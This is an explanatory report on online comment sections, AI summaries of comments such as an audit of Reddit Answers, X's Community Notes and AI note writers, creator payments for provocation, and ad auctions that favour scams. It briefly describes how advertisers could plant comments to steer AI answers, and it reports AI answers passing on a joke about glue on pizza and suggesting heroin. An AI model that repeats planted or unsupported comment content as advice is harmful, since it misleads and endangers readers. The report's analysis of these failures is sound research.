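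Kim and Noh also used a classifier to sort a sample of the comments into civil, uncivil (rude or personally insulting) and hateful (attacking a social group).

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Most active 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Most active 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

The most active commenters were clearly more hostile, but even in the least active group, whose members typically commented only once or twice, 39% of comments were uncivil or hateful. Banning the busiest commenters would have made Naver's comment sections less unpleasant, but many comments would still have been hostile. The study doesn't show whether frequent commenting makes people hostile or hostile people comment more.

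Commenters also differ from readers by gender. Women make up 45% of *Der Standard*'s online readers but only 20% of its active commenters, according to figures that Böwing and Gildersleve cite. In Donati and Song's first campaign, 1.8% of the men who saw a post commented on it, compared with 0.5% of the women. Women were more likely to leave a reaction, such as a like.

The same campaign shows how misleading a comment section can be. In strongly Republican areas, about 7.5% of the people who saw a post reacted to it, and more than 90% of those reactions were likes, loves or "care" emojis. Only 1.3% commented, and fewer than a quarter of the comments were supportive. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the post had been very poorly received. Neither the reactions nor the comments are a representative sample of opinion, because Facebook was showing the posts to people who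 were likely to engage, and those who disliked a post may have had no suitable button to press. On the average post, fewer than one in five comments gave a reason for the writer's position.

### Do readers mistake comments for public opinion?

Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) argue that people use likes, shares and comments as clues to what the public thinks, although these are only weakly linked to real opinion. Journalists also quote comments, which can carry the views of a few commenters to people who never open a comment section. People running fake accounts can exploit this by posting comments that appear to come from ordinary people.

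A false impression of public opinion could become partly true if people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet. Political scientists call this the spiral of silence. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, compared what members of Reddit communities posted with what they said in a private survey. Of the members who believed they held a minority view, 72.1% stayed silent. As a group, those members were half as likely to post as members who believed they were in the majority. Members silenced themselves less often in communities they saw as diverse.

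The Facebook experiment seems to show the opposite, because opposing comments there brought out more support for the post, but both findings can be right. Tapping a heart takes a second and goes unnoticed in the total, while a written comment appears under the writer's name and invites replies. People who feel outnumbered might tap a heart but avoid commenting, which would leave the comment section as lopsided as before.

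Few experiments have directly tested whether comments change people's estimates of public opinion. Donati and Song did so by asking survey participants to guess how many others in the study agreed with a statement blaming Black Americans for being worse off than white Americans, with up to a dollar for an accurate guess. Democrats who had seen opposing comments gave lower estimates of how common progressive views were than Democrats who had seen no comments. The shift was smaller among Republicans, and there was none among Independents.

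This suggests that some readers treat a couple of strangers' comments as evidence of what everyone else thinks, but it doesn't show that the comments misled them. If the Democrats had overestimated how many people shared their views, a lower guess may have been more accurate. Mistaken ideas about public opinion also can't fully explain the fall in donations, because the pattern was uneven, whereas donations fell among both Democrats and Republicans. Some people may have found the comments persuasive or concluded from them that the organization was less trustworthy than it looked.

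## How platforms turn comments into summaries, answers and notes

Some platforms now summarise comments so people can get an idea of a discussion without reading it. In YouTube's mobile app, viewers of some videos with large comment sections can tap "Topics" to see the main themes, which AI identifies and summarises. YouTube's *Explore comment topics* warns that "quality and accuracy may vary". Creators can also get an AI summary of how viewers responded, including feedback for future videos, according to YouTube's *Review & reply to comments*.

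These summaries leave out comments that moderation has already removed. When YouTube (2023) was testing topics, the software ignored comments that were awaiting review, contained blocked words or came from blocked users. Creators could also remove a topic by deleting its comments. Someone who reads only the topics may therefore never learn about complaints that were filtered out or deleted.

### How Reddit Answers builds a reply

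Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, answers questions by combining comments from across the site. Reddit (2025) told investors it had started building the service into its main search. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions condensed from real posts in 20 communities where people seek advice about money, health, law and similar subjects. They asked each question three times and collected the threads the service found, which contained 14.7 million comments.

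The software first searches Reddit for relevant posts. A typical answer uses posts from about seven communities, and fewer than a fifth of those posts come from the community where somebody originally asked the question. The software found the original post for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones, and it was more likely to find original posts with high scores. The posts it used instead usually matched the question less well, but this comparison favours the original post because the researchers had written the question from it.

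Repeating a question often changes the answer. For questions from large communities, two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time. When they did, the two answers were nearly identical in about nine cases out of ten, so most of the variation comes from which posts the search finds.

The software then picks comments from the threads it has found. The median chosen comment scored higher than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median rejected comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.5% of those chosen. The typical chosen comment appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the typical rejected one, so early comments' advantage on Reddit seems to carry over into the answers.

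The software was also more likely to choose formal comments and less likely to choose accounts of personal experience, even among comments with similar scores and positions. These are correlations, and some could arise because comments that answer the question directly also tend to be formal and popular. The main patterns held when Goyal and colleagues looked only at direct replies to the post.

A language model then rewrites the chosen comments as a single answer. First-person singular pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of words in the comments the service quoted, but only 0.06% in the answers. Some of this drop is unavoidable when one text combines several people's remarks, and a phrase like "some people found" can still show where a claim came from. But the answers also used far fewer words about the past, which suggests the software turns stories into general advice. In an invented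 example, "I stopped taking it because I couldn't sleep" might become "This medicine can cause insomnia".

The rewriting also makes the material much less toxic. The average toxicity score from Detoxify, the classifier Morosini and colleagues used on X, fell from 0.059 in the quoted comments to 0.008 in the answers.

The finished answer quotes some comments, with links to the originals, and lists the posts it used, so readers can check them. Readers have to open the thread to see replies that disagreed with a quoted comment.

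### Unsupported claims and minority views

Goyal and colleagues also broke answers into 2,000 claims and used two AI checkers to look for support in the comments. One checker found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate is uncertain because the checkers make mistakes and often disagreed. Both flagged the most claims in answers about finance.

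A summary can also be accurate about every comment it mentions and still misrepresent the discussion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on survey answers, including 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs. The researchers scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. For a question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. There was almost no gap between randomly chosen groups.

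A fair summary should give a rare opinion less space than a common one, so a small gap isn't necessarily a fault. The scores also came from another AI model, whose ratings correlated only about 0.48 with people's ratings. The models tested were from 2025, and newer models or better instructions may improve the results. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that prompts framed in terms of frequencies made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models. On Reddit, however, many unpopular comments are already missing when the model starts writing, so changing the prompt at that stage can't restore them.

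These omissions matter more if readers trust what they see. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment on four publicly debated issues. People who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position than people who saw none, and summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle.

### Jokes, dangerous advice and planted comments

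In May 2024, soon after Google began putting AI-written answers called AI Overviews above its US search results, one of them included advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. Google responded by limiting the use of satire, and of user-generated content in answers that could mislead people. Checking claims against their sources, as Goyal and colleagues did, wouldn't catch this kind of error, because the answer matches the comment it came from.

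Sincere comments can be dangerous too. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that Reddit Answers suggested heroin and kratom to people interested in pain management. A user noticed this while reading a thread in a family medicine community, whose moderators had no way to opt out of the feature. In the 2026 audit, the service declined to answer only about 1% of questions, although many were about health or law. The audit didn't test whether the medical answers were safe.

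Companies also have a reason to plant comments. Social Media Today reports that advertisers are paying more attention to Reddit in the hope that AI search results will recommend their products. Someone planting a recommendation could easily imitate the comments that Reddit Answers tends to choose by replying early and directly to a post, in formal language and with a link. Upvotes would be harder to get, but fake accounts could supply them. The commenter's reputation on Reddit made little difference to whether Reddit Answers chose a comment, once the researchers accounted for the comment's visibility. They didn't try to identify planted comments, so the audit can't show how often this works.

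Planting comments on Reddit may do less to influence general chatbots. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models, with web search available. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations in the models' answers (0.4%) pointed to Reddit. The test did not include Google's AI Overviews, which may use Reddit much more.

### What Reddit's comments are worth

AI companies pay Reddit for access to its users' posts and comments. Google's deal is worth roughly $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. That is about 2% of Reddit's recent revenue. Reddit took in $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $762 million from advertising, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The remaining $43 million came from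 licensing and other sources.

Comments are worth much more to Reddit when people read them on its site. Reddit earned an average of $6.18 per daily user that quarter. At that rate, losing about 2.4 million of its 130 million daily users would cost Reddit as much as Google pays it in a quarter, so Reddit may be better off without the deal if Google's answers keep even 2% of its users away. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has criticised AI Overviews and called Reddit "the antidote to an automated web", according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Reddit's own AI answers keep readers on Reddit, where it can show them advertisements.

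Investors still hope for more licensing money. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21%, their worst drop ever, after that quarter's results included no new deals. Worries about losing visitors from Google probably contributed to the fall. In October, Reddit began moving towards requiring people to log in, although its homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

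Reddit also makes money from comments by offering them to advertisers. Brands can now use positive posts about their products, or summaries of those posts, in their ads, according to Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* (2026). Because the summaries are based on positive posts, they leave out complaints.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X's Community Notes also turn users' contributions into short public texts, but people vote on each finished text before X publishes it. Contributors propose notes that add context to a misleading post, usually with a source, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it gets good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other, an approach known as bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

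X's software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and looks for the numbers that best fit this model:

rating ≈ μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings. The user intercept is high for people who call nearly everything helpful, so their praise counts for less. The user factor represents a person's viewpoint, which the software infers from their past ratings. In practice it closely matches political leaning, with negative numbers for the left and positive for the right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The note factor shows which side a note appeals to. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

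In this invented example, 80 left-leaning people with a factor of −1 and 20 right-leaning people with a factor of +1 rate two notes. The baseline is 0.3 and all user intercepts are zero.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

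For Note A, the model gives 0.3 + 0.20 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for people on the left and 0.3 + 0.20 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for people on the right, which matches their ratings. Note A has the higher simple average because most of the raters are on the left. But its appeal to the left explains much of that approval, so its intercept is only 0.20. If X required an intercept of 0.40, it would show only Note B. Adding another 1,000 enthusiastic left-leaning raters wouldn't help Note A.

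Notes with few ratings also score lower, because the software pulls every intercept towards zero, and the pull is stronger when there are fewer ratings. A simple version of this adjustment multiplies the intercept by n/(n + 2), where n is the number of ratings. Note B would then score 0.44 with 100 ratings but 0.32 with five. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

The model measures agreement, not accuracy, so an accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes it, and both sides can approve of a mistake. However, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

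### Do notes reduce sharing?

Most studies find that people share a post less once it has a note. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that notes reduced further reposts by 46% overall, by 55% for right-leaning posts and by 42% for left-leaning ones. An earlier study run on the platform found a reduction of up to 34%, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025).

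The effect on misinformation as a whole is less clear. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, point out that one research team found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay could explain much of the difference. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, but a note appears after the first 700. Cutting the remaining 300 by 46% prevents 138 reposts, or about 14% of the total. Posts that never get a note aren't affected.

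*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that people write more negative, angry and disgusted replies to misleading posts when the posts carry a note. X shows posts to more people if they are likely to get replies, so this could offset some of the benefit of notes, but the sharing studies suggest that notes still reduce the spread of misleading posts overall.

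### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI programs that propose notes, but human contributors still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% over the following year. Their own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22% of contributors' ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three people have rated them.

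The program is also fairly fast. When it and another writer both proposed a note for the same post, it was first 60% of the time. But it receives a post only after users have made requests or asked questions about it. Even in the broadest of its feeds, half of the posts were already more than three hours old when they appeared.

Of the posts that had a helpful note, 42% had proposals only from AI. Miller and colleagues treat this as extra coverage, but some people may not have written a note because an AI already had. Another 30% had proposals only from people, so human writers still cover posts that the AI writers miss.

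Li and Bakker ran an independent test with their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 100-point scale, neutral and left-leaning contributors rated the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, but right-leaning contributors rated them only about 1 point higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), probably because they usually came later and got fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

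One of the Community Writer's models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. This should make its notes clearer and less partisan, but it also trains the model to write what contributors will approve of. Miller and colleagues judge success by ratings, so their results don't show whether the AI notes are more accurate than human ones.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A lack of ratings seems to be a large part of the reason for the low rate. The typical collaborative note had 5 raters, while the typical human note had 23, and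 most people who rated a first draft didn't come back to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder to write about, as 76.5% of them had attracted no other note.

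## How rewards change what people post

A feed can only rank what people post, and what they post depends partly on which of their earlier posts drew likes, shares and replies. People can also earn an income from such posts, even if they have no interest in the arguments they start.

### Learning from likes

The best-known evidence comes from William Brady, who later led the Bluesky experiment. For the 2021 paper *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to track moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, concentrating on heated subjects such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. People who got more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again in later tweets, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

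This pattern could also arise because a growing scandal both brings outraged tweets more likes and gives people more to be outraged about. The researchers therefore ran controlled experiments on simulated versions of Twitter and found the same result.

Feedback had less effect on people in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* reports that the people who learned to express more outrage over time were mostly political moderates.

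Moral outrage is anger at something a person considers wrong, such as a company poisoning a river. Mocking a stranger's looks for fun is cruel, but it may not express outrage. The study shows that rewards can make people angrier in public, but some of that anger may be justified.

Later studies have looked at hate speech, which attacks people for their religion, race, gender or a similar trait. They test a theory by the communication researcher Joseph Walther that people post hate mainly to win praise from others who agree with them. The table shows four tests as described in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* by Markowitz and Taylor (2025), who carried out the Parler test. Gab and Parler are small networks with little moderation.

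| Platform | Data | What followed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1,000 hateful posts and over 1 million later ones | Likes had no significant link with toxicity in the next post or over three months |
| X | Anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish posts | More hate after likes and agreeing replies |
| Twitter | 1.2 million tweets by US politicians | More incivility after uncivil tweets did well |
| Parler, 2018–2021 | 110 million posts and comments | Less hate in the next message, but more hate in posts and more toxicity in comments a week later |

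Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people may write their next message before they have seen all their upvotes, so the reward takes time to work. That would explain finding no effect on the next message, but not why hate became less likely. In a dataset this large, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. All four studies are observational, so none of them rules out the growing-scandal explanation, which the simulated Twitter did.

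Approval can't be the only reason people post toxic content. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed Reddit users after the site banned many communities at once. Those who became more toxic didn't get more positive feedback for it.

Disapproval may also change what people post, but the evidence is mixed. On Parler, downvotes weakened the link between a comment's upvotes and its writer's later hostility. On X, angry corrections seem to make little difference. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined 8,753 fact-checking replies to 2,898 posts that had received a Community Note. In an exploratory comparison, the later activity of the people who wrote the posts didn't differ significantly whether or not the replies became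 more outraged.

The Bluesky experiment tested whether people copy the tone of what they read, which is a different kind of learning from learning through likes. Eight weeks on an engagement-based feed didn't detectably change what people posted. That result doesn't conflict with these studies, because participants' own posts still went out to other people's feeds and could earn the same likes as before. Brady concluded, according to Northwestern University, that over two months this kind of ranking changes what people see more dependably than what they do. To test the effect of likes on a real platform, researchers would have to change the likes, for example by hiding them from randomly chosen users.

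### What the platforms pay for

When X began sharing advertising revenue in July 2023, it paid people for advertisements shown in the replies to their posts, according to YugaTech's *X (formerly Twitter) launches ads revenue sharing program for creators*. A long quarrel under a post therefore made room for more advertisements that earned the poster money. By early 2026, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), X had switched to paying for views by subscribers in the Home timeline and had more than doubled the money available. It closed that programme on 7 September 2026 and replaced it with one for original content.

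The table summarises the platforms' rules, taken mainly from X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026), TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) and an August 2026 announcement by YouTube.

| Platform | What earns money | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| X | Unique views by paying subscribers in the Home timeline, with at least half the post visible | Subscribers with 500 verified followers and 500,000 Home timeline views by verified users in 90 days |
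| Facebook | Views that qualify, with repeat views and those under five seconds excluded; longer watch time can raise the rate | Invited creators |
| TikTok | Original videos over a minute long, scored on watch time, search value and engagement, among other things | Adults with 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days |
| YouTube | 55% of revenue allocated to long videos and 45% of revenue allocated to Shorts | New applicants with 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days |

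These programmes usually pay the same for a view whether the person likes the post or is appalled by it, and none pays extra for hostility. TikTok is a partial exception, because it doesn't count views from people who dislike the video, according to Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program*.

Replies no longer earn money directly on X, but a post likely to get them still ranks higher and so gets more paid views. The labels X introduced in November should weaken the link between replies and earnings for posts that solicit replies. Similarly, Meta says reactions, comments and shares on Facebook can increase a post's distribution, "leading to more views and, ultimately, earnings". It also advises creators to avoid engagement bait.

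Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). About 40% of the money went to Stories, photos and text posts, which can cost almost nothing to make. *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*, from The Next Web, reports that the main programme grew from about 2.7 million participants to 12 million in just over a year. Dividing $3 billion by those two numbers suggests that the average payment was probably between $250 and $1,100. That is a modest sum in Australia or the United States, but it buys much more in some of the countries where these pages are run.

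YouTube is raising its thresholds, and from February 2027 creators will need 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days to share revenue from Shorts. This may discourage people from setting up many small channels of mass-produced clips. But it also gives a creator with 9 million views a strong reason to seek another million, even by posting provocative videos.

### People who make money from provocation

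The man behind Murray Hill Guy, an X account that posts mostly about dating, described his business to Roytburg (2026) in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains*. X has paid him a little under $80,000 since he started the account in June 2024. He works on it two or three hours a day, and it typically brings in $3,000 to $10,000 a month. He often posts recordings of women's dating profiles and asks his followers to comment on their looks.

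He says he stands by about 80% of his posts and writes the rest to provoke. For one post, he made up a dating story and attached a stranger's photo. The woman in the photo replied with his real name and face, and many people turned on him. He now says he shouldn't have used a stranger's photo, but he also told Roytburg that "any engagement is good". According to Roytburg, X never contacted him about breaking its rules, and it accepted him into the new programme on the first day.

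This is one man's account, and Roytburg also found creators who earn well with less controversy. Creators told Roytburg that payments had changed what people saw but hadn't created the urge to post. X seems to agree, since it called the old programme "misaligned".

Extremists have earned money too. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC found that Facebook had paid accounts described as having white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*). Some of their posts seemed to break Meta's payment rules. Meta wouldn't discuss individual pages, but said that it stops paying creators who break the rules and may remove repeat offenders. In October, *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts* (Pisoni, 2026) reported that Meta's payment programme also included accounts promoting white supremacy before the US midterm elections.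 Creators can join only by invitation, but the programme has 12 million participants, and Meta can hardly have examined each of them closely.

Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) examined 100 English-language YouTube channels that the organisation classifies as publishing hate speech. It estimates that they will generate $13.3 million in advertising revenue in 2026, of which YouTube will keep about $6 million. One channel accounts for about $2.2 million a year. These are outside estimates that depend on the organisation's own definition of hate speech. YouTube's share would be about 0.01% of the $60 billion it took in from advertisements and subscriptions in 2025. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, therefore argues that YouTube tolerates these channels because enforcement takes time and staff and loses creators' goodwill,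 not because it needs the money.

A committed neo-Nazi would probably post without being paid, so these investigations don't show that payments produced the hate. The effect of money is clearer when the writers don't care about the subject. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post in groups supporting One Nation, an Australian political party, without really knowing who leads it. AI makes this kind of work cheaper. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, reports from the Philippines that AI-generated disinformation can earn money on Facebook before fact-checkers catch up with it.

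#### Staged cruelty and mass-produced videos

Some video makers put animals in danger and then film an apparent rescue. YouTube won't pay channels that rely heavily on emotionally manipulative themes, such as a series of animals "in exaggerated distress or peril". It also won't pay for AI videos made from generic templates, realistic fakes of celebrity deaths or disasters, or AI "doctors" who give health advice.

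YouTube set out these categories in July 2026, but Matt Halprin, its vice president of trust and safety, said the underlying policy hadn't changed, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. A channel can lose its payments whether or not it uses AI. Its videos can stay online if they follow YouTube's other rules, so a cruel video might still attract viewers to a channel that asks for donations elsewhere.

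#### How much enforcement would it take?

Suppose a creator earns 50 cents per 1,000 views. A calm post gets 20,000 views and earns $10, while a provocative one gets 50,000 and earns $25. If the platform's only penalty is withholding payment for the provocative posts it catches, it has to catch 60% of them for calm posts to earn as much on average.

Suspending all payments to the account is far more effective. If the platform catches one provocative post in 60 and stops all payments for 90 days, the creator earns $25 a day for about 60 days and then nothing for 90. That averages $10 a day, the same as posting calmly. X suspends payments for 90 days to people who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated, and stops payments permanently after another violation.

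A suspension is less effective if the creator can switch to another account, and it doesn't stop provocation that breaks no rule. But the example suggests that platforms could remove much of the profit without catching most violations. The Global Disinformation Index wants YouTube to publish how it enforces its existing rules against repeat offenders, which would show how close YouTube comes to doing this.

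### How a pile-on forms

In a pile-on, large numbers of people criticise or insult the same person within a short time. It can develop without anyone planning it:

1. Someone posts a clumsy opinion for 200 followers, most of whom know what they meant.
2. An account with a large following quotes the post and adds a scornful comment. Half a million people now see it, and many of them dislike everything they think the writer stands for.
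3. Some of them reply. Each reply can bring more of the quarrel into that person's own feed and help the post reach more people.
4. Newcomers find a crowd already condemning the writer, and some join in.

*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a small group of critics can grow in this way until the punishment exceeds what is useful. Newcomers may also misjudge how angry the crowd is. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers thought people who wrote messages were more outraged than they reported being, which made groups seem more hostile than they were.

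If one in 500 of those half a million people replies, the writer gets 1,000 replies. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. Each participant has written perhaps one sentence and read a few of the top replies, so only the writer sees the total. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that people's instinct to punish wrongdoers evolved in small groups, where far fewer people could have joined in.

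Many of those 1,000 replies may be fair. Legitimate criticism addresses what someone did or argued, and political disagreement can be heated without attacking anyone personally. Cruel replies are meant to humiliate or frighten the person, for example with threats or insults about their body. Even if 950 of the replies are civil, the writer gets 50 abusive ones, and that many civil replies can also be overwhelming. A classifier that scores each reply separately would miss the harm caused by their number. The target matters too, because 1,000 critical replies to a government minister may be a healthy sign.

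In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), Rost, Stahel and Frey studied such storms using 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years. Commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones, although people often blame anonymity for online aggression. Rost and colleagues think many participants see themselves as defending a social norm. If so, they have little reason to stay anonymous, and using their names may win them credit.

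The study suggests that a real-name rule wouldn't stop pile-ons. It doesn't show that such a rule would make people more aggressive, because the commenters chose whether to give their names. Petitions about public affairs also differ from a crowd attacking a private person, who has no press office and may never have expected an audience.

Enjoyment may also lead people to engage. In *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, people who reacted to a tweet with positive emotions said they were more likely to like it, share it and reply to it. Anger had no significant link with sharing or replying. Participants only reported what they would do, and they might behave differently in a real quarrel.

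The account that quoted the original post may also earn money from it. X's payment rules count a reaction to somebody else's post as original content if it adds a genuine perspective. The rules exclude abusive content, but a sarcastic remark that sends thousands of people to a stranger's post may not be abusive itself.

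## How advertising auctions deliver scams

Fraudsters can buy an audience through advertising, while creators have to attract one before a platform will pay them. Platforms sell places in people's feeds by auction, and the software favours advertisements that the viewer is likely to respond to. This usually makes advertising more relevant, but it also helps a convincing fraud reach the people most likely to believe it.

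### How an auction picks an advertisement

Instagram explains to its users that an advertiser first chooses an audience, for example by age, location or interests. When a space opens in somebody's feed, the software gathers the advertisements aimed at people like them and gives each a "total value score". The score combines the advertiser's bid with estimates of the advertisement's quality and of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. The quality estimate depends partly on whether people hide the advertisement and whether it uses sensational language. The advertisement with the highest score wins the space, even if another advertiser bid more.

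According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, an advertiser picks a goal and can set the most it will pay for each result. Meta then uses the predicted probability of that result to calculate an "effective bid". Google ranks display advertisements by bid, campaign goal and quality, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

In a simple version of the auction, an advertiser's effective bid is the price it will pay per result multiplied by the probability of getting one. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $10 for each sale, and a viewer has a 0.02 probability of buying. The shop's effective bid to show that person the advertisement is $10 × 0.02 = $0.20. Real prices are much lower, and this example leaves out the quality of the advertisement.

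### Why likely victims see more scams

Now suppose a fraudster will pay $30 for each person who leaves a phone number with a fake investment scheme. Most viewers have a 0.005 probability of doing so, which makes the fraudster's effective bid $0.15, so they see the shoe advertisement instead. Someone who clicked on a similar scheme's advertisement last week has a 0.01 probability, which raises the effective bid to $0.30, and the fraudster wins the auction. The platform's software estimates these probabilities from people's behaviour, so the fraudster doesn't need to know who is easy to fool.

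Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to their interests. Reuters gives no figure for how many more. Santa Clara County in California makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*, but the complaint draws on the same documents, so it adds little independent evidence.

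The quality score should catch some scams, but people who believe an advertisement have no reason to hide it and may not discover the fraud until weeks later. Fraudsters can also afford to bid high. A shop that spends $80 to make and deliver a $100 pair of shoes can pay at most $20 to win a sale, while a fake shop that delivers nothing can pay almost $100.

Meta's tools can even improve a scam's pitch. In an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the journalist Jeff Horwitz describes buying advertisements in November 2025 that promised a 10% return every week, or more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to spend more on whichever did best. Horwitz declined, but the original advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen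 inquiries.

Horwitz bought the advertisements through resellers with access to accounts that Meta treats leniently. In an earlier test without such an account, Meta's systems shut down flagged advertisements immediately, so an ordinary advertiser might not have got as far.

### Meta's internal estimates

The documents seen by Reuters date from 2021 to 2025 and contain several estimates that later accounts sometimes run together.

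| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Projected revenue from advertisements for scams and for banned goods and services, such as illegal online casinos |
| 15 billion a day | Showings of "higher risk" scam advertisements, which have clear signs of fraud |
| About $7 billion a year | Revenue from these higher-risk scam advertisements |
| 22 billion a day | Scam attempts without paid advertising, such as fake Marketplace listings and dating profiles |

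The $16 billion figure is a projection made late in 2024, and it includes things that are banned but not fraudulent. The $7 billion estimate covers only the more obvious scams and equals about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. If both higher-risk estimates are right, Meta earned about $1.28 for every 1,000 times it showed one of these advertisements.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found that it included many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the true share was close to 10.1% or much lower.

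Meta planned to reduce the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Because the company is growing quickly, meeting these targets might not reduce the amount of money much. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, 6% of Meta's revenue would be about $15.5 billion a year, almost as much as the projection for 2024.

#### Have scams declined?

Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months. A fall that large could well reflect a real improvement, though Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, points out that people may stop reporting scams if reporting takes effort and nothing happens.

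In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. In 2024, a fraudster took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for over a month, and a former colleague lost C$40,000. These examples concern messages and hacked accounts, and Meta may handle reports about advertisements better.

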